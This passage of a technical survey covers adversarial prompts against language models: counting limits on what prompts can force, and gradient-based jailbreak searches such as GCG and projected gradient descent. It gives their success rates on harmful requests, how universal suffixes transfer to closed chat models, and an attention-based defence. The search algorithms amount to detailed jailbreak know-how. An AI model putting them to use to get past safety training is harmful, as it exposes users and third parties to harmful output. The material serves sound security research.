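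Some of the remaining gap may come from the search, which ran for only 3,000 steps and could have missed vectors that work. The measured lengths are therefore lower limits on what soft prompts can do, and the true maximum lies between them and the formula's value.

Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit for soft prompts of any length. They make the stronger assumption that a model cannot distinguish two long inputs whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. Every transformer can then reach only a finite number of texts, but that number is so large that the limit has little practical meaning. For Pythia-160M, the formula guarantees unreachable texts only at lengths above $10^{4{,}000}$ tokens.

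They illustrate this second limit with models fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly on longer ones, even when these fit within the context window (the longest input a model accepts). A limit of $10^{4{,}000}$ tokens is too large to explain these failures. The training on short strings is a more likely cause, and some other prompt might still produce a string that a model failed to copy.

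### How much input it takes to force an output

Counting gives a lower bound on the input an attacker needs. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much is needed in practice. His embedding-space attack adds freely chosen changes to the vectors at the first $a$ positions, just after the embedding step, to make the model produce a particular string of random tokens under greedy decoding.

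His scaling law comes from comparing bits. An attacker who controls $a$ vectors of $d$ numbers, each stored in $p$ bits, controls $adp$ bits. Specifying $t$ output tokens takes $t \log_2 V$ bits. Suppose that fixing one output bit always takes the same number of input bits, $\chi$, which Fort calls the attack resistance. The longest string that the attacker can force, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies

$$adp = \chi \, t_{\max} \log_2 V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{\max} = \kappa a, \quad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

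The number $\kappa$ is how many output tokens one input vector can fix. If every input bit fixed one output bit, $\chi$ would be 1, the limit set by a counting argument.

Fort measured $t_{\max}$ as the length at which half of the attempts succeeded. As the law predicts, $t_{\max}$ grew in proportion to $a$. One vector fixed about 24 tokens in Pythia-70M and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Using only a fraction of each vector's coordinates shortened the string proportionally, and so did requiring one change to work on several contexts at once. Separating the vectors from the output by up to 100 random tokens made no visible difference. At 2,000 tokens, one vector in Pythia-70M still fixed about 8 output tokens.

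The resistance was between 15 and 25 bits across five Pythia models, whose sizes differ by a factor of 40. Fort considers this surprisingly constant. The resistance varied more across all eight models he tested and was 49 bits for Microsoft's Phi-1.

For Pythia-160M, Fort found about 36 random tokens per vector, compared with roughly 90 tokens of book prose in Meyer and colleagues' test. The difference fits the finding that prose is easier to force, although Fort's search was also a tenth as long.

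Fort then compared this with a prompt attack on Pythia-70M. The search started from a context of 40 random tokens and went through the first positions one at a time. At each position it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target string most probable. Forcing one output token half of the time took about 12 replaced tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. From these results, he estimates that a prompt attack needs about 8 attack tokens for each output token, compared with about 1/24 of one token's vector for the embedding attack.

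| Pythia-70M | Replacing tokens | Changing embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Bits under the attacker's control per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens fixed per position | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The embedding attack fixes about 200 times as much output per position as the token attack, but it also controls 525 times as many bits. Per bit, the token attack is more efficient, though only by a factor of 2.6. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model sees only tokens. He concludes that splitting text into tokens is itself a powerful defence, because it leaves an attacker so few bits to control.

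This comparison covers one very small model and targets of at most four tokens. The search also never revised a token after choosing it, so a better search might force the same output with fewer tokens.

A revised version of Fort's paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Meyer and colleagues, who learned of his results separately, expect that their analysis could extend to his setting.

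### Which next tokens a short prompt can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested much larger models on a simpler task in *What's the Magic Word?*. They borrowed their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt, placed before the text, makes the model produce that output next under greedy decoding. A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every text.

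The experiments covered one-token outputs and prompts of up to ten tokens on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. For prompts of one to three tokens, the search worked backwards from the fixed text. At each step, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best. For longer prompts, it used GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues.

The fixed texts were Wikipedia excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens. When the target was the token that came next in the article, the search found a working prompt more than 97% of the time on every model. For the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least likely, the success rate on Falcon-7b was only 46%.

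The last figure is close to that of Fort, who needed about 12 tokens to force a random token half of the time in a model a hundred times smaller. In Bhargava and colleagues' test, a token's initial likelihood had little effect on how long a prompt it needed. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

The search did not reach more than half of the random tokens, even though there are far more possible prompts than possible outputs. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, while the output is a single token. Some tokens may be unreachable from a given text, or the search may have failed to find the right prompt, so the measured rates are lower limits on the true rates.

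Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention step. At a position in the fixed text, the step's output is a weighted average of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. To reach a target vector, the prompt's contribution must cancel any part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target. If the $k$ prompt vectors have limited length, what they can cancel is also limited. A target is unreachable when

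$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k\gamma,$$

where $Y_\perp$ is the part that needs cancelling and $\gamma$ depends on the weights, the fixed text and the greatest length allowed for a prompt vector. The limit loosens in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts have more control. The theorem leaves out the other steps of a transformer, including the one that adds the input back in, and so it excludes no output of a whole model.

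### Drawing out a behaviour instead of a string

An attacker usually wants a certain kind of reply, whatever its exact wording. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, however rarely a model shows a bad kind of behaviour without a prompt, some long enough prompt will bring it out.

They represent a model as a mixture of two text sources, a badly behaved one, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

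$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer lowers $\alpha$. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the theorem makes two assumptions:

- After any prompt whatsoever, the sentences that $P_-$ produces have an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
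- The two sources remain distinguishable. However much text has come before, a new sentence drawn from $P_-$ is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than $\beta$ on average, measured in the natural logarithm of the ratio.

Theorem 1 then states that for any $\epsilon > 0$ some prompt lowers the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that this prompt needs about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

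sentences.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each prompt sentence drawn from $P_-$ adds more than $\beta$ on average to the logarithm of the second fraction. At least one prompt of $k$ such sentences must add at least the average total, so its fraction is larger than $e^{\beta k}$. Because $\alpha$ is fixed, the exponential outweighs it once $k$ is large enough, and the model then behaves almost exactly like $P_-$.

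Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Five sentences multiply the odds by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, which brings them to 72 to 1 in favour of the bad source, a weight of 98.6%. If the bad source started out a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need fewer than two extra sentences to reach the same weight.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common defences. If a system prompt asks for good behaviour, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the service generates $n$ replies and shows the best one, the attacker needs an extra $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. For 1,000 replies and $\beta = 5$, that is about 1.4 sentences.

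### Does the theorem apply to real models?

The paper's abstract says the result applies to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more than that. The softmax gives every text some probability after every prompt, so the abstract's condition, read literally, would cover every behaviour.

A model could ignore its prompt and write each sentence independently, with a one-in-a-billion chance that any given sentence is harmful. Harmful text would then have a nonzero probability that no prompt could raise. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, which has no bad source with a fixed weight. The probability that $k$ sentences are all harmful is $10^{-9k}$, which shrinks towards zero much faster than it would with a bad source of fixed weight $\alpha$.

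Real models may not respond to prompts as the mixture does. Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources in many ways, but nothing guarantees that one of these mixtures has a bad source that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the other source at every length. In the mixture, a run of hostile sentences is evidence that the bad source is writing. But developers could train a model to refuse after such a run, and if the training held for long prompts, these assumptions about the bad source would fail.

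Wolf and colleagues looked for evidence in Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to display a trait such as disagreeableness and used it as a substitute. They then prompted the original model with sentences written by this copy. As the prompt grew, the original's probabilities moved towards the copy's, and its replies took on the trait after about three sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Some replies still contained attempts to avoid the trait.

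The model shifted as the theorem predicts, but the experiment is weaker evidence about jailbreaks. The prompt consists of sentences that already display the behaviour, and the model continues in the same way. Disagreeable opinions are also easier to elicit than instructions the attacker does not have. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the next sentence, and that judging a long answer would require a different scoring function and different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

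They also estimated $\beta$ to be about five times smaller for the version of the model without refusal training. They conjecture that refusal training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, and so easier to bring out. The conjecture is based on two behaviours and on fine-tuned substitutes for the bad source.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

Most long strings cannot be produced by any short prompt, because there are far more long strings than short prompts. Wolf and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, prompts can bring out any kind of bad behaviour. These results are compatible because a behaviour is a huge set of strings, and a prompt needs to produce only one of them.

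Harmful answers are also ordinary prose, which makes up a tiny part of all possible strings. As a rough illustration, suppose that ten of the 50,000 tokens make sense at each point in a text. There are then $10^{30}$ sensible strings of 30 tokens, out of about $10^{141}$ in total. There are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, so every sensible string could have its own prompt. The unreachable strings could all be gibberish.

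Under the same assumption, there are $10^{300}$ sensible 300-token answers. This is far more than the number of 20-token prompts, so no prompt that short can produce most of these answers word for word. That matters only to someone who needs the model to reproduce one exact text, such as a specific paragraph.

The experiments with soft vectors and with short prompts support this distinction, since both found prose easier to force than random tokens. But they tested harmless text, mostly on models without refusal training, and that training may make some sensible texts harder to reach.

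Having enough prompts doesn't guarantee that any of them works, because many prompts can lead to the same output. A model that gave every prompt the same refusal and a model that complied with every harmful request would both satisfy every counting limit. Finding out which one a real model resembles requires searching for prompts.

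## How adversarial prompts are found

A program that searches for a prompt can use the same loss as Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack. This loss measures how improbable a chosen opening of the response is under the model. The embedding attack finds suitable vectors in a second or two, but replacing each vector with the nearest token usually fails to produce a working prompt. Most methods for finding prompts are ways around this problem.

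### Why rounding fails

Suppose a search has found a vector $v$, and the attack still works anywhere within a distance $r$ of it. Rounding $v$ to a token $t$ is then safe if

$$\lVert v - E_t \rVert \le r,$$

where $E_t$ is the token's row in the embedding table. An attack made of several vectors needs a close enough token for each one.

Zhang and colleagues trained a single embedding vector that kept reasoning models from finishing, but it stopped working once they rounded it to the nearest token. To examine why, they trained two such vectors separately and tested points along the straight line between them. The attack loss stayed low near both ends, so small errors in the vector did no harm. When they rounded each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

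They then tried to make the vector more tolerant of rounding by adding random noise to it during training. Training still converged when the noise was about ten times as large as the typical spread of numbers in the embedding table, but the rounded vector still failed. This is probably because random noise mostly points in directions that don't matter to the attack, while rounding removes what distinguishes the vector from ordinary tokens.

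Rounding at regular intervals during training did not help either. The loss jumped at each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink. Other ways of measuring the nearest token also failed. However, one vector rounds to only one token, and perhaps no single token can keep a model reasoning forever, in which case no rounding rule could have worked.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried moving each token's embedding by a small gradient descent step and rounding to the nearest token after every step. This converged more slowly than the method they ended up using. A step that covers less than half the distance to the nearest other token makes no progress, because it rounds back to the token it started from.

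*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that proposes vectors, converts them to the nearest tokens, runs the model on the resulting text and scores only that result. The search therefore does not reward a vector for an effect that disappears when it is converted to tokens. The method needs no gradients, so it works with black-box access. Maus, Wong and colleagues used it to find four-token prompts that made an image generator draw a chosen object, even when they banned words related to that object. They allowed thousands of trial prompts for each target.

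### Estimating the effect of a swap

Instead of moving a vector and rounding it, an attacker can ask which token would lower the loss most if it replaced the current one. Fix every position in the prompt except one, and write $L(v)$ for the loss when the input vector at that position is $v$. If the current token is $a$, its embedding is $E_a$. The gradient $g = \nabla L(E_a)$ gives the slope of the loss there, and following that slope in a straight line to another token $b$ gives the estimate

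$$L(E_b) \approx L(E_a) + g \cdot (E_b - E_a).$$

The terms $L(E_a)$ and $g \cdot E_a$ are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $g \cdot E_b$. The token with the most negative value ranks first.

One forward and backward pass through the model gives $g$ at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that pass and a little multiplication are enough to estimate the effects of about a million swaps. Measuring those effects directly would take about a million runs of the model.

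Papers often describe the same calculation in terms of one-hot vectors. A token's one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 in all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, and the gradient for entry $b$ is $g \cdot E_b$. *ADAPT* (2026) states the method's assumption that this number predicts the actual change in loss after the swap.

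### From single characters to whole prompts

*HotFlip* (2017) used gradients to choose character changes, sometimes just one, that fool text classifiers. Wallace and colleagues adapted the idea to tokens and searched for triggers, short sequences that have the same effect on any input. They attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and adding one word made it label 99.43% of the correct inferences as contradictions. The attacks worked much better when they tested several of the best-ranked candidates on the model instead of simply taking the top one.

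*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) used the same search to find out what models had learned. At each step, the program picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once for each, and keeps the token that does best. With the prompts it found, RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. Some of these prompts contained words a person would never have chosen.

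Zou and colleagues turned the search on chat models and called their version greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest true loss.

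GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. It then compares the tested swaps using the model's actual probabilities and makes the one with the lowest loss, even if all of them raise the loss.

GCG considers every position at once, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position before it tests anything. Zou and colleagues gave both the same number of model runs per step. They also tested two gradient methods: GBDA, which works with random mixtures of tokens, and PEZ, which rounds its vectors to tokens each time it runs the model. The table gives the success rates for exact harmful strings and for requests.

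| Method | Exact string, Vicuna 7B | Exact string, Llama 2 7B | Request, Vicuna 7B | Request, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

The advantage over AutoPrompt is largest when the target output is an exact string. On requests to Vicuna, which refuses less reliably, both methods succeeded close to 100% of the time, which left little room to measure a difference.

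GCG forced these strings, which average 16 tokens in the collection, with 20 attack tokens. By Fort's estimate of about 8 attack tokens per output token, 20 would be too few to force most of them. But Fort used random targets, a much smaller model and a simpler search.

For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues chose an opening for the model's reply that both agrees to the request and restates it. If the suffix only had to produce a first word of agreement, it could change the subject, and the model would then agree to something harmless.

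### When the estimate misleads

The gradient estimate is linear, so it ignores the curvature of the loss. The resulting error is small for small steps, which is why the embedding attack can rely on gradients. Swapping one token for another moves the embedding the full distance between them, and the error grows with that distance.

Here is an invented example in which embeddings have only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is

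$$L(x, y) = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2.$$

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 3.5 and the gradient is (−1, 0). There are two candidates.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Token B | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The estimate ranks token B first, but B would double the loss and A would lower it. GCG avoids this mistake if it tests both tokens. But if tokens like B fill the shortlist, GCG never tests A.

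*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports the same problem outside security research. The researchers used a gradient-guided search to find pairs of tokens whose internal states had a chosen similarity. In the earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. They compared this to taking steps that are too large, and solved it by ignoring tokens whose predicted improvement was too large and rejecting swaps that did not lower the loss enough.

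Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that the estimate combines how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it goes, so a long jump in a poor direction can get a better estimate than a shorter one in the right direction. In the example, the jump to B is 3.6 times as long as the jump to A and about 34 degrees away from the downhill direction. Xu and colleagues first keep the candidates that line up best and only then consider distance. They report that this raises the success rate and takes fewer iterations. Their rule would choose A over B. It would not help with a token at (3, 0), which lies exactly in the downhill direction but overshoots, with an estimated loss of 0.5 and a true loss of 5.

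The gradient may not need to be very accurate, because testing candidate prompts on the model catches many of its errors. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's exact gradients with predictions from a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal states. On HarmBench requests, exact and predicted gradients had similar success rates, at 49.4% and 50.9% on Qwen2.5 3B and 17.2% and 19.4% on Llama 2 7B. The predicted version processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests in the same time.

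Suffixes of random tokens, chosen without any search, succeeded on 5.9% of the requests with Qwen2.5 and 8.1% with Llama 2. GCG did far better on Qwen2.5, but on Llama 2 random suffixes succeeded almost half as often as GCG. Some of those successes may be requests that the model would have answered without a suffix.

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses a gradient-free search as a baseline. The search goes through the positions in the prompt in turn, tries random replacements at each, and keeps the best. The paper presents this as a deliberately minimal method, reasoning that if even this finds prompts that trigger harmful behaviour, such prompts must be easy to find. Unlike a blind random suffix, which tests only the effect of random text, this search also includes the effect of repeated testing.

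### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Relaxation methods let each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search, then push it back to a single token. At each position, every token $j$ gets a nonnegative weight $x_j$, the weights add up to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, $\sum_j x_j E_j$. The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

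GBDA already used mixtures, but it did nothing to make the underlying probabilities settle on one token. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) make two corrections after each step. If a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, which is not a valid mixture, the first correction replaces them with the closest valid weights, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This correction tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

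The second correction limits how spread out the weights are, measured by $1 - \sum_j x_j^2$. This measure is zero for a single token and 0.375 for the mixture above. A limit of 0.2 would move the two remaining weights to about 0.89 and 0.11. The program then takes the token with the largest weight at each position, tests the resulting prompt on the model, and keeps the best prompt so far.

Concentrating the weights reduces the rounding error. If the main token has weight $w$ and one other token has the rest, rounding moves the input vector by

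$$(1-w)\,\lVert E_2 - E_1 \rVert.$$

The error is a quarter of the distance between the two tokens at a weight of 0.75 and about a ninth at 0.89. If the loss is steep, even a small error can make the attack fail. In one example on Falcon 7B, the method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens to 10 at each position, but Geisler and colleagues note that it can still take many iterations to find a better prompt.

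They compared the cost of the three methods on Vicuna 7B.

| Method | Iterations per second | Success rate after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 29.3 | 40% |
| Projected gradient descent | 28.2 | 87% |
| GCG | 0.3 | 83% |

GCG is slow because every iteration runs the model on many candidate prompts. Geisler and colleagues report that their method reaches the same results in as little as a tenth of the time. The difference between 87% and 83% is small for a test on 100 requests. They scored replies by looking for stock refusal phrases, and their times are averages over 25 requests processed in parallel. GBDA's 40% is ten times its score in Zou and colleagues' test on a Vicuna model of the same size, so a baseline's score depends heavily on how carefully someone sets it up.

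The second correction contributed little. It lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error.

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, got worse results from their own version of projected gradient descent than from GCG. Under their stricter scoring, it succeeded on 7% of requests with Llama 2, compared with GCG's 10%, and on 19% with Falcon, compared with 45.5%. But they gave every method the same number of steps, which heavily favours GCG because one GCG step takes as long as 94 steps of projected gradient descent at the speeds Geisler and colleagues measured.

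Chacko and colleagues' method again uses free vectors and rounding. It adds a penalty that pulls each vector towards the average token embedding, because the real embeddings cluster around that average. After rounding, the attack did better than GCG on three of five models and equally well on the other two. Chacko and colleagues report that it was about a hundred times faster. Vectors from Schwinn and colleagues' attack, rounded in the same way, had the lowest success rate of the five methods on every model. The comparison did not test the requests without suffixes, so it is unclear how much the suffixes helped on models that rarely refuse.

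The penalty explains only part of the gain. Without it, the method still succeeded on 26.5% of requests with Llama 2, compared with 5% for the rounded vectors from Schwinn and colleagues' attack. Chacko and colleagues also changed other parts of the search, such as how the step size varies. Rounding can therefore work for some attacks, even though it failed in every version Zhang and colleagues tried.

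A later paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the mixtures but also penalizes the gap between each mixture and its most heavily weighted token.

### From tokens to text and back

A token sequence that works in a search may change when it is converted to text and back into tokens. For example, a search may find a prompt in which the token *un* comes just before the token *der*. As text, the two make *under*, and if the vocabulary also contains the token *under*, the tokenizer may return that instead. The model then receives a different prompt, and the attack may fail.

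Some token sequences never result from splitting any text, so attackers who have to send text, such as users of a hosted chat service, have fewer prompts available than the $50{,}000^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Someone running their own copy of a model can avoid this limit by passing it the token numbers directly.

The tokens found by a search can change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by converting the trigger to text and splitting it again after each replacement. They found that this rarely affected the search, because their triggers were only three to six tokens long. A 20-token suffix has 19 places where neighbouring tokens can merge, plus one where the suffix meets the request. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) includes the conversion to text and back in the rounding step,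 so the search works with the tokens the model would receive.

### The same loss, but a harder search

An embedding attack can lower the loss with a small enough step wherever the gradient is not zero, but a search over tokens can get stuck even when a much better prompt exists.

Suppose a suffix has three positions, each holding token A or B. The loss is 3 with no Bs, 4 with one, 5 with two and 1 with three. Starting from three As, a search that accepts only improvements stops immediately, because every single swap raises the loss. GCG makes the best available swap anyway and moves to a suffix with one B. From there, the best swap leads back to three As. Unless its random sample leaves out that swap, GCG alternates between these suffixes and never reaches three Bs.

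*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar gap with a harmless goal. The researchers adapted GCG to find a 20-token suffix that moves a model's internal states towards a target that makes it reply in German. When they replaced the tokens with 20 free vectors and kept the same target, 96.67% of replies from Gemma 2 2B and 93.33% from Qwen3 1.7B were in German, more than with the token search. They attribute the gap to the search over tokens.

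The experiment used only 30 prompts, and there may be no 20-token suffix that comes close enough to the internal target. Mishra and colleagues' theorems already imply that prompts almost never match a steered state exactly. A prompt can clearly produce the behaviour itself, though, since anyone can ask for a reply in German in a few words. Free vectors were not always reliable either. When the target was twice as strong, their success rate on Qwen3 fell to 70% because many replies were empty.

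Ciosek and colleagues tested embedding attacks and GCG, which searches for prompts, on the same three chat models with HarmBench requests. Their strongest embedding attack, which had to stay close to the original embeddings, succeeded on 72.1% of requests with Qwen2.5 3B, 49.3% with Llama 2 7B and 35.6% with Qwen3 4B. GCG succeeded on 49.4%, 17.2% and 5.0%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the embedding tests left out requests that the models answered without an attack. Including them would probably have widened the gap. GCG's 5.0% on Qwen3 4B counts only the prompts that one search found, so it is a lower limit on the success rate that prompts can reach with that model.

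## Why one prompt can work on many requests and many models

GCG's loss covers only the requests and models used in the search, but some suffixes also work on other requests and models. Wallace and colleagues noted in 2019 how much this helps attackers. One person with access to a model's weights can find a string and share it with other people, who can use it without running a search or having access to the model's internals.

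### The experiments of 2023

Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on many requests by adding up the requests' losses and gradients and making the token swap with the lowest total loss. They started with one request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. To make the suffix work on several models, they also added up the models' losses and gradients. The gradients can be added directly if the models share a tokenizer, because each model's gradient then has one entry for each token in the same vocabulary.

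A suffix optimised on 25 requests and one model worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna 7B and 84% for Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2, optimising a separate suffix for each request succeeded only 56% of the time.

To attack closed models, they made two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added these suffixes to the end of 388 new requests.

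| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
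| Any of these suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM 2 are not comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies per request from it and counted a success if any complied. Claude 2 hardly ever complied, perhaps partly because a content filter seemed to block some requests in the chat interface before they reached the model. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than a single one, since GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long string and asked for clarification.

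Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search's 500 steps and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the models in the search.

### Universal but often not transferable

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes from the same combinations of open models on 13 open models. Despite the title, their main negative finding is about transfer between models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful replies, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. The suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B.

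The three resistant models had all gone through preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. The models that were easier to attack had learned to refuse from example replies alone. To test this difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies written by the chat version. The copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, but GCG broke it within the first few steps.

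Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and suffixes optimised on 13B failed on 7B. These results may partly reflect a weak search, because the search often failed even on the models it was attacking. After up to 24 hours of search, suffixes for Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, which left little effect to transfer.

The same experiments are evidence that one suffix can work on many requests. On four models trained only on example replies, suffixes optimised on 25 requests did better on 25 new requests from the same collection. They also worked on other kinds of requests, such as requests for hate speech.

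Meade and colleagues do not dispute Zou and colleagues' measurements. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They accept that transferable suffixes may exist for models with preference training, but argue that GCG does not find them reliably, since most runs did not produce a suffix that worked on most other models.

### One request and one model can be enough

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that a suffix optimised for one request can work on others. They used GCG to optimise 50 suffixes, each for one request on one model, and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, suffixes used only on their own request succeeded 34% of the time, while the best suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

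Fewer than 10% of the suffixes generalised strongly. The comparison also overstates how well the best one did, because Huang and colleagues chose it on the same 50 requests they used to score it. But that choice cannot explain why, as they report, even an average suffix did better across all the requests than the tailored suffixes did on their own.

A perfect search could not produce this result, because each request's own suffix would work at least as well on it as any other suffix. Huang and colleagues attribute the result partly to luck, since rerunning GCG with ten random seeds gave suffixes of very different strength. Some requests also led to better suffixes than others, even on average over the ten runs. They also suggest that the loss is poor, so a suffix optimized for a different request can work better than one optimized for the request being tested. A poor loss could also explain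 why Zou and colleagues' shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than the separate ones.

If a suffix found for one request works on dozens of others, it probably does something more general than force a particular opening. Researchers have looked inside the models to find out what it does.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

The chat service inserts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix affects the internal states at these positions. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

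They then blocked the attention from the suffix to the markers in 1,000 successful attacks, and nearly all of them failed. Starting the reply with an agreeing opening did not fully restore the attacks' success, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening. In the reverse experiment, they used 300 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair made the same request but only one succeeded. Copying the attention outputs at the markers from the successful run into the failed run made most of the failed attacks work.

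To measure how much a suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention step's output $Y$ at the last marker is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it. If the suffix tokens together contribute $Y_s$, the suffix's share is

$$D = \frac{Y_s \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

All the tokens' shares add up to one. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), so that $Y$ is (4, 0). The suffix's share is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's share shrank.

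Among 350 suffixes, those with a larger share in layer 20 tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The pattern also held among only the attempts that the model refused, so the larger share was not merely a by-product of compliance. Still, this correlation leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained.

Changing attention on purpose is a stronger test than correlation. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for attention from the suffix to the markers, the average single-request suffix worked on more requests:

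| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

They also tested a defence that shrank the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the markers to a tenth of their size. On a set of GCG prompts, 60% of which had worked, it cut the success rate to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two general tests fell by about two points at most. However, the suffixes came from searches on the undefended models, and an attacker could run a new search with the defence in place.

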